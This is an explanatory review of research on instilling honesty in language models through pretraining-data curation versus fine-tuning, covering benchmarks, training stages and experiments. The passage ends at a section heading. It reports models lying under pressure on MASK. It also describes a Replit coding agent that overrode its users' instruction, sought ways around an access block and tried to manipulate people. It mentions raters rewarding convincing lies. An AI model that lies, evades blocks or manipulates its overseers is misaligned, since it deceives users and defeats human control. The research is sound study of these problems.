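# Can honesty be instilled by curating pretraining data rather than by fine-tuning?

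## What honesty means in a language model and how such a model is trained

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers build one in two broad stages. In pretraining, the first and longest, they run trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and code through the network and repeatedly adjust it to predict the next token better. The resulting base model can continue a recipe or a legal brief but does not reliably act as an assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into one using example conversations and rewards for good replies. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) note in *Alignment Pretraining* that research on making models behave as intended has concentrated on post-training.

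The alternative is to choose pretraining text that encourages honesty. If dispositions learned early are more deeply ingrained than those added at the end, such a model might also stay honest for longer. Testing this requires a measurable definition of honesty and some care in deciding where pretraining ends, which is less obvious than it used to be.

### One question, four answers

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. It answered that you may develop arthritis, which is a common misconception. The answer alone does not show how the model came to give it.

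A language model is honest if it says what it takes to be true, and truthful if what it says is in fact true. A model that repeats a misconception may have learned it as fact, in which case it is honest but not truthful. Or it may have repeated the misconception because the user seemed to expect it, when it would have given a different user the right answer, in which case it is neither honest nor truthful.

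A model might also have no settled view and guess. Its fault is then in its calibration, the match between the confidence a speaker states and how often the speaker is right. A well-calibrated speaker who claims to be 70 percent sure is right about seven times in ten, but a model that flatly states a guess about arthritis implies that it is nearly certain. A correct guess would have been true by luck and just as badly calibrated. A model with no settled view can instead say that it does not know, which is honest and well calibrated, but truthful only in the sense that it asserts nothing false.

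The second part of honesty is not trying to make others believe what one thinks is false. A model that replied "many people with arthritis cracked their knuckles for years" might be using a true statement to mislead.

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, write the main distinction as conditions on every statement S:

- Honest: if the model states S, it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the model believes S, then S is true.
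- Truthful: if the model states S, then S is true.

A model that is honest (it says what it believes) and undeluded (its beliefs are true) is therefore truthful. Better information, though, only corrects the model's beliefs. For example, a model might believe the arthritis myth and also tend to agree with whatever its user says. If it is then taught the facts about joints, it will answer correctly when asked neutrally but still agree with a user who is sure the myth is true. That agreement was a sincere mistake before the model learned the facts and is a lie afterwards, so the model has become more accurate but, if anything, less honest.

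Evans and colleagues also describe the reverse danger, which they call strategic delusion. If training rewards both honesty and a convenient falsehood, a model can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. This matters particularly for pretraining data because the choice of text can change both what a model believes and how it behaves. An experimenter who sees fewer false answers still has to find out which of the two changed.

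### Tests of truthfulness and tests of honesty

For some years TruthfulQA was the usual benchmark. Lin and colleagues wrote its 817 questions, which some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. 437 of them remained after the researchers removed those GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, and the other 380 were not filtered this way. A human participant gave true answers to 94 percent of the questions, compared with 58 percent for the best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family, as one would expect if models learn misconceptions from the text they imitate.

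The scoring counts "I don't know" as true, even where the model could have given the right answer. Only 21 percent of the best model's answers were both true and informative, so nearly two thirds of its true answers gave little information. A developer could raise the score a good deal just by making a model decline more questions.

The larger problem is that TruthfulQA does not establish what a model takes to be true, so a better score is fair evidence of truthfulness but rather weak evidence of honesty. A model that believes the arthritis story and a model that knows better get the same mark for repeating it. Lin and colleagues acknowledged that it would be hard to decide systematically whether a model really "knows" an answer. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report in *The MASK Benchmark* that later, larger models reversed the early trend and scored better with size. They interpret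 such gains largely as gains in knowledge.

Ren and colleagues designed MASK to measure honesty directly. Whether language models believe anything is disputed, so they use a working definition in which a model's belief is the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided that it answers related questions consistently.

1. The experimenters ask about a fact three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the answers disagree, they record "no belief".
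2. They put the same fact into a situation that gives the model a reason to misstate it.
3. A second language model works out which answer each reply commits to, and a program compares the reply under pressure with the belief. A mismatch counts as a lie. A separate comparison of the belief with the facts gives accuracy.

For the knuckle question, the pressure might be an instruction to write advertising copy for a firm that sells finger splints. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of pressure, including requests for made-up statistics, drafts that already contain a falsehood, and invitations to stand by an earlier lie. The table shows how the two tests would treat each kind of answer, assuming for MASK that the model gave it under pressure.

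| What the model does | Honest? | Truthful? | TruthfulQA mark | MASK mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the myth and repeats it | Yes | No | False | Honest, with an inaccurate belief |
| Knows better and repeats it | No | No | False | Lie |
| Has no view and guesses | Disputed | Only by luck | Depends on the guess | No belief, so no lie |
| Has no view and says so | Yes | Yes | True but uninformative | No belief, so no lie |

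The definitions differ on whether a confident guess is dishonest when the model has no belief about the answer. Evans and colleagues require an honest system to avoid asserting anything it does not believe, so the guess breaks their rule. MASK counts a statement as dishonest only if it contradicts something the model believes, so the guess is not dishonest under its definition.

Ren and colleagues checked the automated pipeline's verdicts by labelling 150 examples by hand, and agreed with it on 86.4 percent. They also took GPT-4o out of its role after each reply and asked whether it had lied. Its answers matched the pipeline's labels 83.6 percent of the time. That is too much error to rely on any single verdict, but it is probably tolerable for an average over 1,500 examples, as long as the errors are not mostly in one direction. The benchmark measures only outright falsehoods, not attempts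 to mislead with true statements or by leaving things out.

In early 2025, no model in Ren and colleagues' main comparison was clearly honest in more than 46 percent of cases, and the lying rates they list ranged from 27 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to score higher on accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 means the two rankings are identical) but lower on honesty (−0.60).

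The negative correlation should be discounted somewhat, because smaller models give inconsistent answers more often and so have fewer recorded beliefs to contradict and fewer chances to lie. A companion post, also titled *The MASK Benchmark*, reports that other versions of the metric weaken the correlation without changing its sign. One of these, the normalized score, excludes every case in which the model has no identifiable belief. The post's authors are confident that honesty does not improve with scale, but not that it falls.

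Those scores no longer reflect the best models. On the normalized measure, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives about 45 percent for its own model and several others, and 88.3 percent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, gives 95.4 percent for that model and 90.3 percent for the earlier Opus 4.6. However, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more often follows instructions to assert claims it knows to be false.

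Ren and colleagues infer from their correlations that high honesty scores probably depend more on design decisions and fine-tuning than on the abilities a model gains in pretraining. That inference is reasonable, and it favours post-training. But the compute in those correlations measures only how much training a model had, not what its text was like, and hardly anyone had chosen pretraining text for honesty. The finding therefore doesn't settle whether curation would work.

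Tests of abstention let a model answer or decline, and measure whether it guesses or admits ignorance on questions it cannot get right. This skill is awkward to teach. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence had a language model turn public documents into short factual questions. A reviewing model then replaced the answer with "I don't know" wherever it depended on a particular product, record or unstated date. For each question, the team sampled four replies using a prompt from the abstention test AA-Omniscience, and kept those that were fully correct or that abstained. The "I don't know" labels therefore depend on the kind of question, not on what the model being trained knows. The filter also keeps an abstention even when the same model answered the question correctly in another reply. A model could learn from this data to recognize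 questions that look unanswerable, which is a useful part of knowing the limits of its own knowledge but not all of it.

Few experiments on pretraining data use any of these measures of honesty. Tice and colleagues, for example, scored their models on 4,174 two-option questions about what an AI should do in situations involving deception, power seeking and similar behavior. Picking the honest option shows what a model predicts an AI assistant would choose, but it doesn't show whether the model's own statements match its beliefs.

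### The stages of training, and the one in the middle

Most developers now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training. The model still learns to predict the next token, but on a smaller and more carefully selected set of documents. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes midtraining as a stage for using better data, gradually reducing the size of each adjustment to the network, and training on longer texts.

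Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example conversations that show the wanted replies. Preference training comes next and uses pairs of replies in which one is better than the other. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own replies and a scoring program or another model rewards the good ones. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) follow this order in *Olmo 3* to train a family of fully open models. The K2 Team used a different order for its largest model, starting with reinforcement learning and finishing with supervised fine-tuning.

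The training stages differ greatly in size. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, another open model. "T" stands for a trillion tokens and "B" for a billion.

| Model | Pretraining | Midtraining | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon, largest model | 15.1T | 1.9T | 330B (supervised fine-tuning only) |
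| SmolLM3 | 8T | 3.2T | 37.5B |
| Olmo 3 | 5.93T | 150B | 45B |
| Tice and colleagues' experimental models | 500B | 50B | about 4B (supervised fine-tuning only) |

Post-training uses roughly 0.5 to 2 percent as many tokens as pretraining, but token counts are a poor guide to how much each stage influences the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured how much extra information a pretrained model needs to perform well on mathematics, translation and instruction following. For some of these tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough. They did not study honesty, but if it behaves at all like those tasks, a small amount of late training could instill it and presumably could also remove it.

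The midtraining column varies far more, from under 3 percent to 40 percent of pretraining, partly because developers disagree on what counts as midtraining. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, note that the term has no standard definition and use it for any phase between pretraining and posttraining. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) uses "pre-training" for everything up to the finished base model: 10 trillion tokens of general text, another trillion that passed a stricter quality filter, and a final 0.9 trillion with reasoning and agent data mixed in.

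Midtraining makes it hard to separate the effect of pretraining data on honesty from that of fine-tuning. It uses the same method as pretraining, but its content has moved a long way towards that of post-training. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and worked reasoning into Olmo 3's midtraining data to prepare for the later stages, and the K2 Team included records of an assistant at work, already in the finished model's chat format. Supervised fine-tuning is also next-token prediction, usually with only the assistant's replies counting towards the loss. The same honest conversation could therefore be used in either stage, with little difference beyond the name of the stage.

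Tice and colleagues count midtraining as part of pretraining, and they found that changing only the midtraining text brought most of the benefit they measured. Someone who counts midtraining as a later stage could read the same result as evidence for late training.

When data enters training may matter separately from how much of it there is. Liu and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and varied when specialized data was introduced. Code worked well in large proportions if introduced early but needed smaller proportions if introduced late, and a larger share did not make up for a late start. They measured prediction error on code, so the result is at most a hint about dispositions such as honesty.

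### What developers can change, and how to tell whether it lasts

A developer can curate pretraining text in four ways. Filtering removes unwanted documents from the corpus. Rewriting changes the objectionable part of a document but keeps its subject matter. Tagging, or conditional training, keeps the document and puts a marker (a control token) in front of it to indicate its quality. The model learns what kind of text follows each marker, so its operators can later run it with the marker for good text. Upsampling raises the share of wanted documents by adding more of them, often synthetic ones written by another model.

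Tice and colleagues tried two of these methods on text about AI. A blocklist flagged 9.3 percent of their pretraining data for removal, while the synthetic documents they added came to about 1 percent. Filtering, rewriting and tagging all require someone to tell good text from bad across the whole corpus, which is especially hard for lies.

Durability is how much of a disposition remains after something that could weaken it, and researchers can test it in three ways. The first is to give identical post-training to models that differ only in their pretraining text, as Tice and colleagues did, and check whether their behaviour still differs. The second is benign fine-tuning, which is further training on harmless material such as mathematics by someone who is not trying to change the model's conduct. Businesses routinely do this to adapt a model to their own work, so a disposition that fades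 under it will fade in ordinary use. The third is adversarial prompting, which uses inputs written to bring out the unwanted behaviour and does not change the network. The pressure prompts in MASK are a fairly mild example.

Only the second and third of these allow a direct comparison between the two options. Honesty from pretraining has to survive post-training, but honesty from fine-tuning does not, because post-training is what produces it. The starting level also matters, because a model whose honesty score drops from 95 to 80 loses more than one that drops from 60 to 55 but is still much more honest.

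## Three answers to the question

Researchers disagree about which stage of training should make a model honest. Some would start in pretraining, because they think early habits are hard to remove. Others think later training has much more influence on how an assistant behaves. A third group would use both, because they think a model learns different things from documents than from example conversations. Most of these researchers write about alignment in general, meaning that a model behaves as its developers intend, and treat honesty as one part of it. Some of their arguments apply to honesty better than others.

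### Start in pretraining

Korbak, Shi and colleagues made the best-known argument for this position in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). A language model learns to imitate its training text, which includes falsehoods, offensive comments, private data and buggy code that nobody wants an assistant to produce. Developers usually let the model learn to imitate all of this and then try to train the habit out. Korbak and colleagues argue that this works worse than preventing the habit from forming. They cite earlier studies that had difficulty removing training data from large models' memory, especially as the models grew. They also conclude from their own experiments that good behaviour depends closely on how much feedback a model receives, and pretraining has room for far more feedback than a short fine-tuning stage at the end.

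The premise about forgetting does not fit honesty well. A model that has learned the myth that cracking knuckles causes arthritis needs to lose the tendency to assert it when it knows better. It does not need to forget the myth, since an assistant has to know what people wrongly believe in order to correct them. Evidence that models retain their training data is only indirect evidence about how hard that tendency is to remove.

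"Never learning" also overstates what Korbak and colleagues propose. They prefer to keep the bad text and tag it, because they think filtering reduces a model's abilities, makes it less robust and can amplify social biases. Tagging might stop falsehoods from becoming the model's default, but the model still learns to write them and could still produce them.

Roger Dearnaley, who has promoted the approach in a series of blog posts, adds an argument against reinforcement learning. In *The Best Way to Align an LLM* (2025), it runs roughly as follows:

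1. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well. If the rater, the person or program that gives the scores, overrates some kind of reply, the model will tend to find it and produce more of it.
2. Human raters make predictable mistakes, such as rewarding flattery. An automated rater would have to be much smarter than the model to be free of exploitable flaws, and nobody can build one for the most capable models.
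3. Next-token prediction has no rater to exploit. If 1 percent of the examples are bad, the model should behave badly about 1 percent of the time, but nothing in training pushes it to seek out the bad cases.

Dearnaley concludes that alignment comes down to curating a dataset, a task developers already know a good deal about. The result would not be perfect, but Dearnaley thinks a model whose judgement was reliable even 90 percent of the time would be good enough, because several models or several runs could check one another.

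Steps 1 and 2 seem especially relevant to honesty because a rater can often tell only whether a reply looks honest, so a convincing lie may score as well as the truth. This counts against reinforcement learning, but it doesn't favour pretraining over supervised fine-tuning, which is also next-token prediction without a rater. To prefer pretraining, Dearnaley therefore has to rely on the claim that more data produces more reliable behaviour. A model with good pretraining will usually still go through reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning and coding, and it can exploit flaws in those scores too. The proposed cross-checks would also miss some errors, because copies of a model that learned the same falsehood will tend to agree on it.

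Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout, worries about a narrower body of text, the claims that powerful AI will have bad goals. *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) argues that training a model to predict such claims makes it more likely to adopt bad goals. When a developer tells a model that it is an AI assistant, the model continues the text using patterns it has learned about how AIs behave, many of them from science fiction and warnings about AI. If the AIs in those texts usually deceive people, the assistant may too.

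Korbak and colleagues' argument implies that a health forum full of myths about knuckle cracking is a problem. Turner's argument applies instead to text such as a novel in which a computer lies. Turner asked for experiments before any large response, and Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes him calling the effect of such text "pretty hypothetical". Tice and colleagues designed their study of text about AI to test for that effect.

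The last premise is that post-training is shallow. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites findings that post-training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply and the words that mark its style. Supporters of early training infer from this that the base model's habits survive post-training, and they point to experiments in which models drift back towards those habits after further training. They also note that developers use far fewer tokens for post-training than for pretraining.

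### Later training matters more

The same observation about shallow changes can support the opposite conclusion. If a small change of style turns a base model into a good assistant, the base model must already have had nearly everything it needed. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. They fine-tuned a base model on a thousand carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning, and human judges fairly often liked its replies at least as much as those of the leading assistants of the time. The comparison measured the judges' preferences and did not test honesty.

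Applied to honesty, the hypothesis would be roughly that a base model learns to continue many kinds of text, including court testimony, sales patter, corrections and hoaxes. Predicting what a liar will write next requires learning how liars write. Post-training then determines which of these voices the assistant uses. On this account, lies in the corpus do little harm, provided the model does not learn them as facts.

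In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". They fine-tuned models on increasing amounts of data and found that the models learned the right format from a few examples, while their reasoning kept improving with more. In one comparison, a model with general chat training got most of its mathematics problems wrong, yet a language model judge much preferred its answers to those of a more accurate model with mathematics training. This should worry anyone who grades honesty by reading replies, because a model can quickly learn to sound careful and candid, and a judge may not notice that only its manner has changed.

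Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. They took a base model and adjusted only its final layer, which turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next token, to match the finished assistant's predictions as closely as possible. This reproduced the assistant's avoidance of toxic and harmful replies and most of its improvement on TruthfulQA. Chen and colleagues attribute the rest of the improvement to reasoning and the use of context. Since TruthfulQA does not separate honesty from knowledge, the rest may have little to do with honesty.

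Much of this dispute turns on what "superficial" means, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues restated the hypothesis in terms of program length. For a task T, a level of performance δ and a model θ, they define the task's complexity as the length of the shortest program P that reaches that level with the model's help:

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T, using θ, ≥ δ }

The program may contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of changes to the network. Under the hypothesis, a pretrained model makes this length small for many difficult tasks. This does not imply that a few examples bring a model to its best possible score, so the hypothesis is compatible with what Raghavendra and colleagues found. Chen and colleagues count only changes to the final layer as superficial, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason for that restriction. They do not specify how short a program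 must be to qualify.

In the experiments, pretrained models could perform well but sometimes needed a very long program to do so, and post-training made much shorter programs sufficient. If honesty works the same way, a base model could be honest but would need a lot of direction, and post-training would make honesty easy to get. But the definition doesn't favour good conduct, so the shortest program for lying well might be just as short.

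The case for post-training does not depend on the superficial alignment hypothesis. If the hypothesis's critics are right that post-training also teaches new skills, post-training has more influence than the hypothesis implies.

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, makes the case without relying on the hypothesis. Some readers had complained that stories about misaligned AI might cause the misalignment they describe. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* (2025), the group replies that pretraining is "a minority influence" on alignment. Its main evidence is that Claude behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like a film robot. Claude also seems to share the company's interest in animal rights, which most people who write on the internet lack. The group attributes unintended faults, such as sycophancy, more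 often to what post-training rewarded than to pretraining text.

The group expected post-training to matter more over time, and reasoning training alone to use about half of all training compute by 2026. It admits it knows of no formal argument linking a stage's share of compute to its share of influence over a model's values. The opposing argument, which relies on token counts, has the same weakness.

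Later training may still fail to make models honest. The AI Futures Project expects training on difficult tasks to produce models that pursue success and treat rules as obstacles. If the group is right, post-training is the main threat to a model's honesty as well as the main way to instill it. The group describes a coding agent at the software company Replit that edited a file after its users had told it not to. When Replit blocked its access, the agent looked for ways around the block, then tried to manipulate people into editing the file.

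In post-training, a developer can compare a model's replies with its beliefs, as the MASK benchmark does, and reward those that match. Curating pretraining data can't do this, because a document reflects its author's beliefs, not the model's. A doctor who believes that cracking your knuckles is harmless is honest in saying so, but a model that believed it was harmful would be lying if it said the same. This is probably the best argument for using post-training to instill honesty, but the method needs a rater that can reliably detect mismatches, and Dearnaley expects raters to fail at this kind of job.

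### Use the stages for different things

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) argue in *Model Spec Midtraining* that example conversations often don't make clear what the model is supposed to learn from them. Suppose the examples show an assistant admitting that it does not know something. A model could learn from them to say only what it believes, to sound modest, or to avoid claims that a user might check. All three lessons fit the examples equally well and lead to different behavior only in new situations.

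Li and colleagues therefore first train the model on synthetic documents about its Model Spec, a statement of how its developer wants it to behave. These documents explain the intended principles and the reasons for them, and the example conversations that follow show the model how to act on them. Li and colleagues report that the same conversations can lead a model to different values depending on which documents came first, and they call the two kinds of training "complementary".

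In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) suggest why documents taught facts better than conversations in their tests. Models learn most of their facts from documents, and learn from conversations mainly how to use them. If a developer tries to teach a new fact through conversations in which the assistant states it, the model might learn the fact, or it might learn that the assistant makes things up when asked about that topic. Trying to make the model better informed could therefore make it less honest. Kutasov and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

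They also hypothesize that a model follows its post-training in situations that post-training covers well, and otherwise behaves as pretraining led it to predict an AI would. Tice and colleagues call such predictions the alignment prior, meaning the range of good and bad behaviour a base model predicts for a character such as "an AI assistant".

This would explain much of the disagreement. The AI Futures Project draws mainly on how Claude usually behaves, and post-training covers ordinary use fairly thoroughly. But the fears about science fiction concern unusual situations, such as an AI learning that its operators plan to replace it. If Kutasov and colleagues are right, an honesty test that uses only familiar kinds of pressure will make post-training look sufficient even when the prior is bad.

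Few people now defend pretraining as a replacement for later training. Korbak and colleagues objected to relying on fine-tuning alone, and Tice and colleagues describe their method as "a complement to post-training". Dearnaley has also moved toward this view. *Claude is now alignment pretrained* (2026) welcomed Anthropic's use of documents about good behaviour, but Dearnaley conceded in the discussion that "Alignment Midtrained" might be more accurate. Dearnaley also described alignment training as pointing to human values that the model has already learned about, which is quite close to what Zhou and colleagues said about knowledge in general. One commenter objected that Anthropic had shown the benefits lasting through reinforcement learning for harmlessness, but not for capabilities.

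The combined view is the most plausible of the three, partly because it is the hardest to refute. Almost any experiment in which both stages help is consistent with it. A more definite version is that documents change what a model learns from the same later examples, so that using both works better than putting all the effort into either one. The combined view also does not require the documents to appear throughout pretraining. If adding them in midtraining is enough, a developer can apply the method to an existing base model and has much less reason to rebuild a whole corpus for the sake of honesty.

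### Where the answers part

The views lead to different expectations on six points that experiments can address:

- What a model learns from a mixture of true and false text. It may learn to assert falsehoods, as the argument about unlearning assumes, or it may mainly learn that some people assert them.
- Whether removing or tagging bad text helps. People who favour early training expect a benefit but disagree about the method. If post-training selects among voices the model already knows, removing the liars might achieve little and leave the model worse at recognizing lies.
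- Whether anyone can label honesty across a corpus. A program can often recognize an insult from the words alone, but a lie and a sincere mistake can be the same sentence. Without usable labels, filtering and tagging for honesty would fail in practice even if the theory behind them were right.
- Whether added documents change what a model does. A model could learn to describe an honest assistant very well without becoming one.
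- What post-training achieves on an ordinary base model. If it reliably produces honesty there, curating the corpus has little to add. If it rewards convincing falsehoods, the case for starting earlier is stronger.
- What survives post-training. If later training dominates, models with different pretraining should behave much alike after the same post-training. If early habits persist, the differences should remain or come back with further fine-tuning. The combined view expects them mostly in situations that post-training did not cover.

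## What a model learns from text that is partly false

Pretraining text often contradicts itself. Some web pages say that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis and others say it doesn't, and a base model has to learn to predict both kinds of page.

For each token, the model gives every possible continuation a probability. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose 70 of every 100 forum posts about knuckle cracking repeat the myth. If the model gives the myth a probability p in that context, its average loss is

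−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.7. A model that was 99 percent sure of the truth would do much worse. If only 5 of every 100 medical articles repeat the myth, the best prediction in that context is 0.05. Training therefore rewards a model for matching how often each answer occurs in each kind of context, and no term in the loss refers to truth.

In practice, a network has limited capacity and has to handle contexts it has never seen, so it can't exactly match how often each answer appears in its training text. It can therefore favour one answer over another, and the true one might have an advantage if it is easier to learn.

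### Scattered errors and consistent ones

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus, the errors were random, so a step that should give 2x + 15 might give 2x + 11. In the other, the wrong solutions followed a single false rule for each type of problem, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c. The correct and wrong solutions had the same format, and no cue before a solution showed whether it would be correct.

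Krestnikov then listed every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced for a problem, and calculated the correct solution's share of the probability:

share = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + the sum of P(wrong) over all the listed wrong solutions)

A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50 percent, because half the solutions it saw were correct. The table gives the results and pair accuracy, a more common measure that tracks how often the model prefers the correct solution to one particular wrong one.

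| Parameters | Random errors: share | Random errors: pair accuracy | Consistent false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

Only the largest of these models preferred correct solutions to random errors, and the preference was modest. On a second corpus, made with a different generator, the figure at the same size was 59.4 percent, and the preference already appeared at 12 million parameters. The smallest models' shares are very low partly because these models perform poorly on the task itself. When Krestnikov trained a 3.5-million-parameter model on a related corpus with no false rule, the correct answer still got only 64.1 percent of the probability, compared with 99.7 percent for an 86-million-parameter model.

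When the false solutions followed consistent rules, every model gave the correct solution the higher probability in slightly less than 50 percent of cases. The shares were below half because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to get higher probabilities. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7 and 49.3 percent.

Krestnikov reports one exception, from a separate experiment in which the false rule added a fixed number to the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct. This rule was perfectly consistent, yet the correct answer's share was 62.6 percent at 3.5 million parameters and 55.6 percent at 86 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, so it isn't clear exactly which false rules escape correction.

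Pair accuracy overstates the preference for truth by a factor of three to four. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 50 percent and divides the other 50 percent equally among ten wrong answers, the correct answer will be more likely in every pair, by 50 percent to 5, even though half the answers the model generates at random would be wrong.

The same splitting does help in ordinary use, though. When a model gives its single most likely answer, it will often be right simply because the probability of error is spread across different wrong answers. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8 percent of test problems this way, compared with 35.5 percent for models trained with a consistent false rule.

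Krestnikov's original explanation was that correct solutions follow one compact rule, while the model has to memorize random errors one by one. Two experiments designed to confirm this did not. In one, making a false rule more complicated did not increase the correct answer's share. That share seems to depend on whether the model can predict the error from the problem. In models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, it was 55 to 57 percent when the errors were random and 43 to 45 percent when one digit in the problem determined which error appeared. Even then, the correct answer usually beat the specific wrong answer determined by the digit, so the low share may reflect lower confidence more than a preference for the false system.

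If this also holds for ordinary text, scattered errors such as misremembered dates and arithmetic mistakes do less harm than misconceptions that people repeat in the same form. The knuckle myth and most propaganda are of the second kind. Krestnikov got a similar result with Wikipedia paragraphs. When one version consistently replaced "France" with "Japan", "Paris" with "Tokyo" and so on, models preferred the true paragraph only 46 to 49 percent of the time.

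For consistent errors, the outcome depends mainly on how common they are. When the false rule supplied 60 percent of the solutions, the model preferred it in 72 percent of pairs. When it supplied 80 percent, the model preferred it in 90 percent. A curator might therefore help by changing the ratio of myths to corrections, without removing every myth. But these were small models trained mostly on formal mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones. The experiments also measure which answer a model predicts, which is evidence about its truthfulness but only indirect evidence about its honesty.

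### Who seems to be writing

Krestnikov's problems contained no hint of who had written each solution, but web pages usually contain some. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that models use such hints to separate truth from falsehood. According to its persona hypothesis, a model infers from the context whether the writer belongs to a truthful or an untruthful group, and continues the text accordingly. This would be possible only if the truthful writers in the model's pretraining data shared a recognizable trait, such as a formal style.

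Joshi and colleagues tested the second part by training small models from scratch on arithmetic. Each equation began with a label for its author, and each operator had a true and a false meaning. In one corpus, some authors nearly always used the true meanings and others the false ones. In the other, every main author used true meanings for some operators and false meanings for others.

The models then had to predict how new authors would answer for a fourth operator, given their work for three others. After training on the first corpus, a model predicted correct answers from an author who had been truthful so far. After training on the second, it predicted false answers from even the most truthful new author, because the most similar author in its training data was wrong about that operator. Both corpora contained the correct answers, but the model trained on the second had not learned a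 general concept of a truthful author that it could apply to new ones.

Joshi and colleagues also examined the internal state of the model trained on the first corpus. Before the model answered, this state contained both the true and the false result, whichever kind of author the model was imitating. This supports the idea that later training selects which kind of author the model imitates, because if both answers are already there, fine-tuning only has to change which one the model gives.

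They tested that idea on Alpaca, an already trained model. They fine-tuned it on true answers to some of the TruthfulQA questions, then asked it questions about unrelated facts. An automated judge rated 39 percent of its answers truthful before fine-tuning and 74 percent after, while human ratings rose from 32 to 58 percent. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia did not help. However, "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, and a model can learn that quickly. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, truthfulness rose only from 54 to 59 percent, well within the margin of error.

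The persona hypothesis suggests that a curator could make reliable sources easy to recognize as a group, rather than delete falsehoods. The risk is that the model learns the style of those sources instead of their reliability. A hoax can copy the style of a news report, and Joshi and colleagues don't know which features their models relied on.

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found signs of this confusion in much larger models. They tested copies of Olmo 3 saved at many points during pretraining. Each test began with a series of claims that were obviously true or obviously false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan, and each claim was labelled correctly. The model then had to judge either a surprising truth, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year, or a common misconception. The labelled examples were equally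 consistent with "true" meaning that a claim is true and with "true" meaning that it sounds plausible, so only the model's answer on the final claim shows which rule it followed.

The models switched back and forth between the two rules throughout pretraining. They did the same on tests where a superficial pattern competed with the real task. In one test, the answers to a series of sums ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model had to solve the next sum instead of continuing the count. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 got 81 percent right after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0 percent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady, so the drop was not a general loss of ability.

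The temporary swing probably wasn't a change of belief either, since the model could have learned about days on Mercury and still misinterpreted the task in the examples. But it makes the effect of curated text harder to measure, because a comparison of two corpora that uses one saved copy of each model could easily pick up such a swing.

Wen and colleagues also tried to control the swings by choosing data. They identified text in the original training run that had pushed the model towards solving the sums, and text that had pushed it towards continuing the count. They then continued pretraining from an intermediate checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model. Randomly chosen text produced the usual swings, while each selected set kept the model consistently on the intended behaviour.

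This is direct evidence that pretraining data can stabilize how a model generalizes, but it covers only the sums, not truth. It is doubtful that the method would transfer to truth, because a copy of the model that did well on one test often did badly on another. The method also needs an earlier training run, with many saved copies, to show which text had which effect.

The swings can still matter after post-training. Wen and colleagues gave the same general post-training to two copies of the model, saved at 4.5 trillion and 4.9 trillion tokens. They then tested both for harmful compliance, not honesty, by writing the start of a harmful reply for the model to continue. The earlier copy, which had generalized better on their tests, resisted 53 percent of the time, and the later one resisted 21 percent of the time.

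### Why a perfectly true corpus is not enough

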